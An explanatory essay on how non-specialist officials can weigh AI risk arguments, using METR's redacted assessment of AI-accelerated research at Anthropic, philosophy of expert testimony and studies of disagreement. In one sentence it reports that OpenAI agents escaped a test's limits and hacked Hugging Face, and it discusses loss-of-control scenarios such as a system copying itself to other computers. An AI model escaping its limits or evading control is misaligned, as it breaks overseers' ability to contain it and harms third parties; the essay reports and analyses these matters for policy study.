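# Training civil servants to judge AI risk arguments they cannot technically check

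## What officials are asked to judge and why they cannot check it

Governments are making policy on advanced artificial intelligence while specialists disagree about how dangerous it is. Much of the preparation falls to officials, meaning here civil servants and other public employees who advise or decide on policy and have no specialist training in AI. They usually receive an AI risk argument, a chain of claims that ends in a conclusion about how likely or how bad some harm from AI is, or about what to do. The harms range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. A handful of companies build the most capable models, called frontier models, and hold much of the evidence. Attempts to help officials include courses, advisory bodies and procedures in which experts challenge each other's claims. These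 attempts draw on research into expertise and forecasting and on a longer history of scientific advice to governments.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A report from November 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty officials face. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could make progress compound, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

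METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

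METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group, produces the index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible ways of running the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been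 too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain too.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the missing items by type: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Losing the details of bottlenecks is serious because whether the acceleration continues depends on whether something, such as a shortage of computing power or data, will hold it back. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani,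 2026, Associated Press) reports that METR found no such bottleneck, but readers cannot see how METR reached that conclusion.

An official can still establish a fair amount from this report in an afternoon. METR states the terms of its access, the type of evidence missing and its funding, which comes from donations. It took no fee from Anthropic but had free use of its models. METR also discloses that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that the company dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The official can also look for public data that point the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April, fitted several curves to past results on four measures of ability, tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting, and found strong evidence of acceleration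 on three of the four. But Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, a new type of model. The public record therefore supports the claim that progress has sped up, but offers little support for the claim that this is because AI is doing the research.

An official cannot check the 80% figure, the scores of unreleased models or the missing bottlenecks. The official must trust METR's reading of these, and METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

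The same investigation showed how much a carefully worded public statement can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up the company's work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers with only the public August report could not have worked that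 out.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. That agreement adds less support than it seems to, because METR got its data from Anthropic. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

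### The argument in autumn 2026 and the officials in it

The METR report came out during a public argument that had been running since the summer. In July several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The same month Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years above 10%, and members of Parliament questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about it, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. President Trump's administration, meanwhile, had been encouraging companies to police themselves.

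Readers interpreted the METR report differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. METR's reasons for a lower figure include an unusually slow earlier period, which would make any later rate look fast. METR also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

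Officials meet this argument in several roles. A policy lead owns the government's line and drafts what the minister will say. An analyst reads the METR report and tells the policy lead which numbers are reliable enough to use. The minister's adviser has to turn that into something the minister can use before the next question in the chamber. Advisers may also have interests to declare. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objected in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research funder. A regulator needs a finding firm enough to act on and to defend if a company contests it. Legislative staff prepare the letters and questions that a committee like Byrne's uses to try to get evidence at all.

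### Five kinds of claim

The conclusion of a risk argument can depend on quite different kinds of premises, which have to be checked in different ways. A single briefing often mixes them without distinguishing them.

Checking claims about what AI systems do now takes considerable work, even though these claims look the easiest to check because someone can run the system. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, all supplied by Anthropic. METR added a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR called the result preliminary. An official cannot do any of this and can at best ask whether a second tester with separate access found the same thing.

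Forecasts take time to check, and waiting may not be enough when the event is rare. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and an official thinks each is equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without one, the first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the official's confidence in the first expert should fall only from 50% to about 48%. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are a far more useful check on a forecaster, because there will be many of them and the results will be known soon.

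Causal claims require someone to rule out other explanations. METR did some of this when it used internal figures to rule out faster growth in computing power as the source of Anthropic's acceleration. For harms that have not happened yet, the causal claim is a series of steps: AI speeds up AI research, capabilities outrun safety work, a system acts against its developers, and nobody manages to stop it. Good evidence for the first step adds little support for the last.

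Claims that a policy would work are even harder to judge. White's letter to Byrne mentions a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. An official judging it would want to know how a regulator would measure the speed, how it would catch a company that cheats, and what would happen without the limit. Measuring the speed already seems to be a problem. If the law set the limit at one and a half times the historical rate, Anthropic would comply under some of METR's analyses and break the law under others.

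Measurement cannot settle value judgements. Byrne and White agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about how much commercial secrecy the public should accept when its own safety is concerned. An official can still check whether someone has presented a value judgement as a finding. For example, someone who forecasts that a risk is low may also call it "low enough", but that is a decision for people who answer to voters.

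### Four obstacles to checking

Lack of skill is the most obvious obstacle, but lack of time is at least as common. An official who does not know what a benchmark or a confidence interval is will take "twice as fast" as a plain fact. On 30 November the MP David Reed asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model and about proposed American powers to halt AI development. The answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), is dated 3 December, and three days is too short to reproduce eleven weeks of METR's work.

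Training can reduce both by teaching officials where to look first, though it cannot give them more time. METR's reviews open with their terms, which can overturn a first impression. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could veto or redact their review but cut nothing. The November report still rests on much more evidence, despite its heavy redactions, because Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked solely from the company's own risk report and had none of the later access.

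Training does not solve officials' lack of access. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British government's AI testing institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), and the US administration was keeping its own AI security framework unpublished. The Foreign Office's December answer describes the institute as continuing to test "the world's most capable models" before deployment, but it is unclear from this whether the institute tests all of them.

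*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company does not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic shows evaluators a great deal and lets them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity by a METR employee, objects that if evaluators publish only a high-level verdict, outsiders cannot tell a good investigation from a friendly one. Cotra concedes that intellectual property and limited staff rule out complete openness. Most officials would benefit from publication indirectly. They could not analyse the data themselves, but university scientists with no stake in the company could, and would disagree in public if METR had got it wrong.

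Even full access would leave some questions that nobody can yet settle. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. If Byrne's committee gets its confidential copy, it will face the same uncertainty. Cotra writes that the wider field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that company claims on the subject are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Specialists also get surprised. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. When two specialists disagree, an official has to choose between them without the knowledge to test either, which philosophers call the novice/two-expert problem.

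### What counts as better judgement

Better judgement, for an official in this position, has three parts.

The first is calibrated belief, which means that about 70% of the things an official thinks are 70% likely should turn out true. After the METR report, an official might sensibly believe that Anthropic's benchmark progress has very probably sped up, that a doubling is a reasonable central guess but the true figure could be well above or below it, and that AI more likely than not caused most of the speedup. The last belief rests on evidence the official has not seen.

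The second part is having reasons that stand up when a minister or a court asks for them. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report is a useful example. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research by the models in question was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. An official who judges a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it can say that a claim is probably right but badly supported, which is often the correct advice.

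Third, decisions should hold up if one side of the argument proves wrong. Onwurah wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements exist for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. A duty to report serious incidents is a fairly small burden if the danger turns out to be small, and it provides warning if the danger is large. A long halt to AI development is a much worse choice if the pessimists are mistaken, and so is waiting for proof if they are right. Sometimes no option is one that both sides could accept, and then the official has to tell the minister so.

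Officials' confidence is a poor guide to how well they can judge AI risk arguments, although it is the easiest thing to ask about at the end of a course. In its review of the February report, METR discounted Anthropic's survey on internal use of its models, partly because of the sample size and framing, and partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Those respondents were describing tools they had used themselves, and officials rating their own grasp of AI risk have less to go on. A good course can also lower confidence. Someone who arrives sure that AI research has doubled in speed, and learns where the 1.1 and the 2.9 come from, ought to leave less sure, but a questionnaire that counts rising confidence as success would record this as a failure.

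## Signs a non-specialist can use to choose between experts

An official who cannot test what two experts say can still look for cues to which one is more reliable, such as a record of accurate predictions or payment from a company with a stake in the answer. Much of the current thinking about these cues goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which set out the novice/two-expert problem.

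### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman's novice has no opinions about the experts' subject, or none firm enough to use, and has to decide without time to become an expert. Scientists judge one another partly by checking a colleague's views against their own, which the novice cannot do. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how well each can see.

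Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a non-specialist might use to choose between experts: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who judge experts (including the institutions that award degrees and accreditation), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A non-specialist can use experts' arguments to choose between them in two ways. The first is to judge an argument directly, by accepting its premises and seeing that they support the conclusion. This rarely works between rival experts, because much of a technical argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only a specialist can verify. The second is to judge indirectly, by watching how the experts argue. If one expert answers all the other's evidence and the other never answers in return, the non-specialist can infer who probably knows more without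 being able to judge any single answer. Quickness and polish are much weaker signs, since a coached witness can have both.

On experts' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap does not prove that the companies bent the results, since they may mostly fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Either way, a favourable conclusion in a company-funded study is weak evidence, because nearly all such studies reach one, while an unfavourable conclusion deserves a good deal of attention. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot. If researchers competing for money habitually overstate their findings to outsiders, agreement within the field will not expose the problem.

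Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past claims because a claim that only specialists could assess when it was made can become checkable later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Experts whose predictions keep coming true can then vouch for others, including people they have trained. Goldman acknowledges that novices often won't be able to check track records. A juror, for example, has no chance to look up the records of the expert witnesses.

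### When a second expert adds evidence

Officials can easily overrate agreement between experts who did not reach their views independently. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a new AI model can break into a well-defended network unaided. An expert says that it can. The official believes this expert would say so 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the odds triple to 3 to 9, or 25%. If a second, equally reliable expert runs separate tests and reaches the same view, the odds triple again to 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the second expert only read the first one's report and repeated it, the official should stay at 25%, however many other people repeat it.

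Goldman derives the general rule from probability theory. The official should multiply the odds by

P(second expert agrees, given that the first is right) ÷ P(second expert agrees, given that the first is wrong).

An expert who repeats everything the first expert says would endorse a mistaken report as readily as a correct one, so the endorsement should not change an official's confidence in the report. Two experts are independent, for this purpose, to the extent that the second would have caught the first one's mistakes. Most real cases fall in between. For example, a second expert who reads the first one's report critically might endorse 90% of correct reports and 60% of mistaken ones. If the official initially gave the report a 25% chance of being correct, an endorsement would multiply the odds by 1.5 and raise that chance to 33%, while a refusal to endorse would divide the odds by four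 and lower it to about 8%. An official can therefore learn more when someone who usually goes along with a view rejects it than from one more endorsement.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle that an opinion taken entirely from someone else adds nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, explain the objection that Goldman's calculation assumes the novice's trust in the first expert stays the same. People usually choose whom to follow, and they may choose well. Someone who can't forecast the weather may still be good at choosing a forecaster with a good record. Learning that sensible people rely on that forecaster is then a reason to trust the forecast more.

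Coady is right that people who follow an expert without checking the claim can add some evidence, but they are no substitute for a second investigation. Suppose there is an even chance that the first expert is as reliable as before and an even chance that the expert is useless, and would make the same claim 40% of the time whether or not it is true. The expert's word now raises the official's confidence in the claim from 10% to only about 16%. The official then learns that a well-informed colleague follows this expert without checking the claim. If the colleague follows good experts 90% of the time and useless ones 30% of the time, the official's confidence should rise to about 20%. But no number of such followers can raise it above 25%, the level that a single expert known to be reliable would justify.

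Barnett's *Belief Dependence* suggests a test that needs no arithmetic, which is to ask whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second. In one example, one person tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, and millions of people do it by how the birds strut. Each method is right 90% of the time. When the millions call a chicken male and the one person calls it female, an onlooker has no good reason to side with the millions, because they all used the same method and were bound to agree. Forecasters who extend the same benchmark trend are in much the same position.

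### Checklists, and learning the language of a field

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers something closer to a checklist, for anyone with a high school education and access to the web. The first check is expertise, which Anderson ranks in eight levels, with lay people at the bottom, scientists from other fields in the middle, and active researchers and then leaders of the field at the top. Lay people should give much more weight to testimony from someone who regularly publishes in the field. The next check is honesty. Bad signs include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

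Anderson's third check, for what she calls epistemic responsibility, is whether experts answer to other researchers. It counts against them if they withhold data for no good reason, go to the press before their peers, or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. In Anderson's example, a person who denies evolution says there are no fossils showing one species turning into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossil whales, and the denier repeats the claim. Readers who know nothing about whales can still see that the denier has not answered the evidence. But they would not catch a denier who wrongly answered that two of the fossils were reptiles, because that would look like a reply.

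Anderson advises lay people who have made these checks to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts even if a few dissent, and to suspend judgement until there is one. In the test case, climate change, a reader who starts with a web search and Wikipedia soon finds that the main international panel put the chance that humans had caused most of the recent warming at 90% or more, and that a survey of the research literature found no papers rejecting the theory.

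AI risk has no such consensus, so an official who followed this advice would suspend judgement. Suspending judgement may be right, but the minister will still need a recommendation. Some of the warning signs are also misleading for AI. Much of the work on the most capable models appears in company reports and blog posts, and the companies withhold data, partly for good reasons. An official who applied the checklist strictly would mark down nearly everyone who has seen the evidence. Checking whether experts respond to criticism is still useful. METR, for instance, published alternative analyses that gave much lower figures than its headline estimate.

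An official may also learn more about a field than the outsider Anderson has in mind. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, fluency in its language without the ability to do the work. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In one test, he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine other specialists tried to pick out the physicist. Seven could not tell, and two chose Collins.

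Fluency like this comes from long conversation with specialists, so an official who moves to a new post every two years will not gain it. But a government could keep a few people on AI long enough to learn to tell a standard objection from a new one and a settled result from a hoped-for one. They still could not run the experiment that settles a dispute. They might also adopt the views of whichever group taught them the language, so they should spend time with more than one group.

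### Weighting experts by their past errors

Computer scientists have a precise way of using track records, which they call prediction with expert advice. The novice starts by giving every expert the same weight and predicts whatever the weighted majority predicts. When the outcome is known, the novice multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by a fixed number below one, β, and repeats this for the next question. *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1994) starts from a version in which an expert who has made m mistakes has a weight of β to the power m. If β is one half, and after twenty questions one expert has made four mistakes and another seven, the first has a weight of 1/16 and the second 1/128, so the first has eight times as much influence.

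This method guarantees a limit on regret, the gap between the novice's total error and that of whichever expert turns out to have been best. Warmuth (1994) describes a method of this kind whose regret, for many ways of measuring error, is at most a constant times the natural logarithm of the number of experts. Because this limit does not grow with the number of questions, the average regret per question shrinks towards zero. The novice doesn't need to understand the subject or, as Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues stress in *How to Use Expert Advice*, assume anything about how the outcomes come about. Herrmann (2022) applies the approach to Goldman's problem.

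The guarantee is of little use without frequent feedback. If the experts give probabilities and the error is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the constant is one half, so the total regret with ten experts is at most about 1.15. Over a thousand forecasts, that is about 0.001 each, which is negligible. Over three forecasts it is 0.38 each, which is more than the 0.25 error of a novice who ignores the experts and always says 50%. The guarantee is even less useful for claims about catastrophe, which may never produce an outcome to score. Even with enough feedback, it only ensures that the novice does about as well as the best expert, who may still be poor.

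Even perfect records can mislead when people act on them too early. Huang's *Track Records* simulates agents who estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each agent tosses the coin once a round, sees everyone's complete prediction record and partly adopts the views of those with the best records. On average, these agents ended up less accurate than agents who relied only on their own tosses. Some had done well early by luck, others copied them, and soon everyone's views were too similar for anyone to tell them apart by their records. When agents waited fifty rounds before listening to anyone, accuracy improved greatly. The model is much simpler than real research, and Huang notes that a similar model by other researchers, in which trust builds up slowly, gives far more hopeful results. Still, many AI forecasters became well known for one or two striking early predictions, and an official should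 want to see a longer record before giving them extra weight.

### The five cues applied to AI risk

Credentials are little help in choosing between the top experts in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the methods behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, but LeCun has dismissed the idea. All three would be on the top rung of Anderson's ladder.

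It is also unclear which field's credentials should count. People who build AI models know most about how the models work and how quickly they are improving. Security specialists and engineers are mainly the people to ask whether a hostile system could take over a power grid, and people who study governments are the ones to ask whether governments would react in time. Researchers in the small field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have thought longest about loss of control. But people who find the danger implausible seldom choose to work in that field, so asking only alignment researchers biases the answer towards alarm. Asking all machine-learning researchers brings in many who have never studied the question. An official can avoid some of these problems by asking each expert about the premises closest to that expert's own work, and giving no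 extra weight to an eminent person's view of the other premises.

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show that the worry is respectable, which is useful to a minister who thinks of it as science fiction. But many signatories had read the same few books and papers, and some worked for one another. Surveys of AI researchers cover a wider group, although many respondents have met the same published arguments. Sceptics have shared sources and loyalties too. An official learns more from the few people who changed their minds, and from groups that reached similar results by different methods.

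Debates give only modest help, because both camps have rehearsed their answers for years. The useful sign is when one side stops replying to the other's objections, as Anderson's denier did. Someone does this if they say that people can always switch a dangerous system off, but never respond when told that it might copy itself to other computers first. So does someone who says that a superhuman system would obviously seek power, but never responds when asked why a system trained on other goals would do so.

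Every side has interests at stake. AI companies benefit when customers and investors think their models are powerful, and warnings of danger can encourage that belief. They also benefit from reassuring regulators. Staff at safety organisations have jobs and grants that depend on people taking the danger seriously. Some critics work for companies that want fewer rules, and others study AI's present harms and compete with safety researchers for attention and money. Anyone who has spent ten years publicly predicting disaster or dismissing it also has a reputation to protect.

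Experts on every side have interests, so interests alone cannot show who is right. They are more useful for deciding which claims to check first and for spotting statements that go against the speaker's own interests. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, which removed an obvious financial reason for silence, though he could still benefit from being a famous critic. When a company announces that its own model may be dangerous, the motive is harder to judge, because the announcement could drive away customers or serve as advertising.

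A good record on short-term forecasts, such as forecasts of benchmark scores, is weak evidence of good judgement on the larger questions. If METR's central estimate is right, Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of this year's speed-up in AI research was too low. That would be slight evidence against Greenblatt's judgement of the pace of research, and almost none against Greenblatt's views on whether people could keep control of the resulting AI.

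### Whether using the cues already takes expertise

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that the cues are the right ones but denies that novices can use them well enough to settle a live dispute. In a debate, Levy expects a well-prepared speaker to outshine a genuine expert who lacks the same skill. Novices also can't tell whether experts who agree are independent enough. Scientists properly rely on one another all the time, only someone who knows the field can tell when they have started to defer too much, and dissenters can always allege groupthink. Appealing to people who judge experts raises the question of which judges to trust.

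Levy's best example concerns track records. If a car's new brake pads work well, the owner knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them. Similarly, if a company adds safeguards to an AI model and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous.

On this view, people mostly use cues to extend trust that they already have. Climate sceptics check credentials and funding just as their opponents do, but they start out trusting different institutions. Levy compares a novice who judges between experts to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement in someone else's field. Experts are unreliable when they do this, and a novice has even less knowledge to draw on. In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) also doubts that the public can judge between disagreeing experts.

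Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, agrees that most cues are weak, but argues that lay people can rely on science as an institution. Debating skill has no substantial weight, and prizes and citations mostly reflect past work. But lay people can know in broad terms that science trains its members, rewards criticism and encourages competition. He therefore advises them to treat scientists as experts in a minimal sense and follow the large majority among them, unless they discover that a field has stopped working properly, for example because it excludes some positions.

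The advice to follow a large majority of experts works well for climate change but less well for AI, where there is no such majority. Some of the conditions for following it are also doubtful in AI. Grundmann wants research to be free of outside motives, but much of the work on the most capable models takes place inside companies that sell them.

A better reply is that officials can do more than the novices Levy describes. Levy mostly has in mind members of the public who watch a dispute from outside and can only choose whom to believe. A government can ask both sides what evidence would change their minds, require them to declare their funding, and pay a third group to repeat a test. Levy also concedes that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree on.

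Levy proposes that societies make these signals more trustworthy, as they did with food laws and trade associations when buyers could no longer know their sellers personally. This is a job for governments, which might start on AI with a public register of experts' interests and regular scoring of their forecasts. In the meantime, the signals are good enough to rule out some bad sources and show where to ask harder questions. In a dispute between well-informed people who have thought about it for years, the signals will rarely justify more than a modest lean to one side.

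### What lay people manage in experiments

There is little direct evidence on how well people choose between experts. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) reports that nobody has produced a systematic account of how novices do it, and draws instead on research into how people judge messages in general. People ask whether a speaker was in a position to know, whether the speaker has been right before, what the majority thinks and whether the speaker has a reason to take care. These habits closely resemble Goldman's list. But large groups also systematically depart from them by following gurus or denying well-established science.

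The closest thing to a test of lay judgement on scientific claims comes from psychology, where many well-known findings have failed when other teams repeated the experiments. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict from descriptions whether 27 findings would hold up. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when also told how strong the original evidence was. Psychologists betting on a different set of studies were right 71% of the time (Dreber and colleagues, 2015).

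The improvement from 59% to 67% is encouraging for people who write briefings, because a plain statement of how strong the evidence is seems to help readers who could not have judged that themselves. The 59% is less likely to carry over to AI risk. Most people know something about how other people behave and can recognise an implausible psychology result, but they have no similar basis for judging claims about how an AI system will act once it is more capable than its makers.

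Checking a source is easier to teach. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), watched ten historians, ten professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and could be misled by a professional-looking design or an official-sounding name. The fact checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind the site, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached sounder conclusions in much less time. In a study of 499 students in a school district, published by Wineburg and colleagues in 2022, students who took six fifty-minute lessons in the method improved more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes.

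An official could learn to look up a source online in a morning, and the skill suits a field full of institutes with neutral names and undisclosed backers. It will not help much in choosing between Hinton and LeCun, since a search would confirm that both are eminent. Searching can also mislead people. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) reports several experiments in which people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites, which happened more often when they searched for the story's own headline or web address. It is safer to search for an organisation's name and funders than for the wording of its claim.

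## Taking a risk argument apart to find the point of disagreement

An official who cannot tell which of two experts is right may still be able to work out what they disagree about. That takes much less knowledge, because experts who reach opposite conclusions often share most of their premises. The official can then ask what would settle each premise they do not share, which might be a test, the passage of time, a clearer definition or a minister's decision.

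### Five types of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts premises into five types. A definition sets what a term covers, such as what counts as control of an AI system. A current fact is about how things are or have been. A forecast is about what will happen, for example that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will arrive gradually. A causal premise is about what leads to what, for example that a policy would work. A value premise is about what is good or bad.

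Evidence can narrow disputes about facts, forecasts and causes. People who disagree because they use a word differently need to explain what they mean by it, and people who disagree because they hold different values have to negotiate.

Koçak and colleagues applied the scheme to almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Its interviews with researchers, executives and others often last two or three hours. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. A third, GPT-4.1, compared both summaries with the transcript and wrote a final one. The first two models then listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, labelled each premise by type, and recorded how the premises fitted together. GPT-4.1 again made the final choice. To find premises a guest never stated, the models treated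 the argument as coherent and worked out what else had to be true for the conclusion to follow. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances.

To find disagreements, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, even if the two guests had never met. They used models to judge whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they used the models to find the premises that clashed and to judge which clashes would disappear if the speakers settled another one. Koçak and colleagues use the term "root" for a clash that depends on no other.

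### Where the two sides part on existential risk

For 76% of the conclusions, the supporting argument had at least one unstated premise. Guests nearly always stated their forecasts and facts, but often left out values and definitions, presumably because they thought them obvious. The table shows how often guests left each type of premise unstated across all topics. For existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future), it also compares how common each type was in the arguments with how often it was the root of a disagreement.

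| Type of premise | Left unstated | Share of premises, existential risk | Share of root disagreements, existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact | 9.1% | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | 4.9% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Cause | 32.3% | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Value | 42.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 39.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the roots are causal claims or forecasts. This is probably mainly because nobody in the debate defends human extinction, which leaves little room for disagreement about values, and because superintelligence does not exist yet, so claims about it have to be causal or forecasts. Pessimists mostly describe a system whose goals leave no place for people, or technology that advances faster than people can oversee it. Optimists reply that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals.

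The pairing of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, shows how far the method can reduce a dispute. The models found seven disagreements and traced them to three underlying questions. The first is a forecasting question, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones. The third is whether the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to each new technology, holds for a disaster that allows no second attempt. An official could put all three questions to both men and ask each what he would expect to see in the next two years if he were wrong.

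LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. One person could believe both, as most people who fly believe both about aircraft. The two men do disagree about how AI will develop, but part of the gap between their conclusions is about how much safety is enough, which is a question of values.

Values are also more likely to matter when the discussion turns to policy. Koçak and colleagues compare the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs. Both expect AI to eliminate many jobs, but they disagree on two causal questions, whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help. They also disagree on two value questions, one of which is whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action. Officials mostly deal with arguments like these,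 which end in a recommendation. An official who concluded from the study that the AI debate is hardly about values would be poorly prepared for them.

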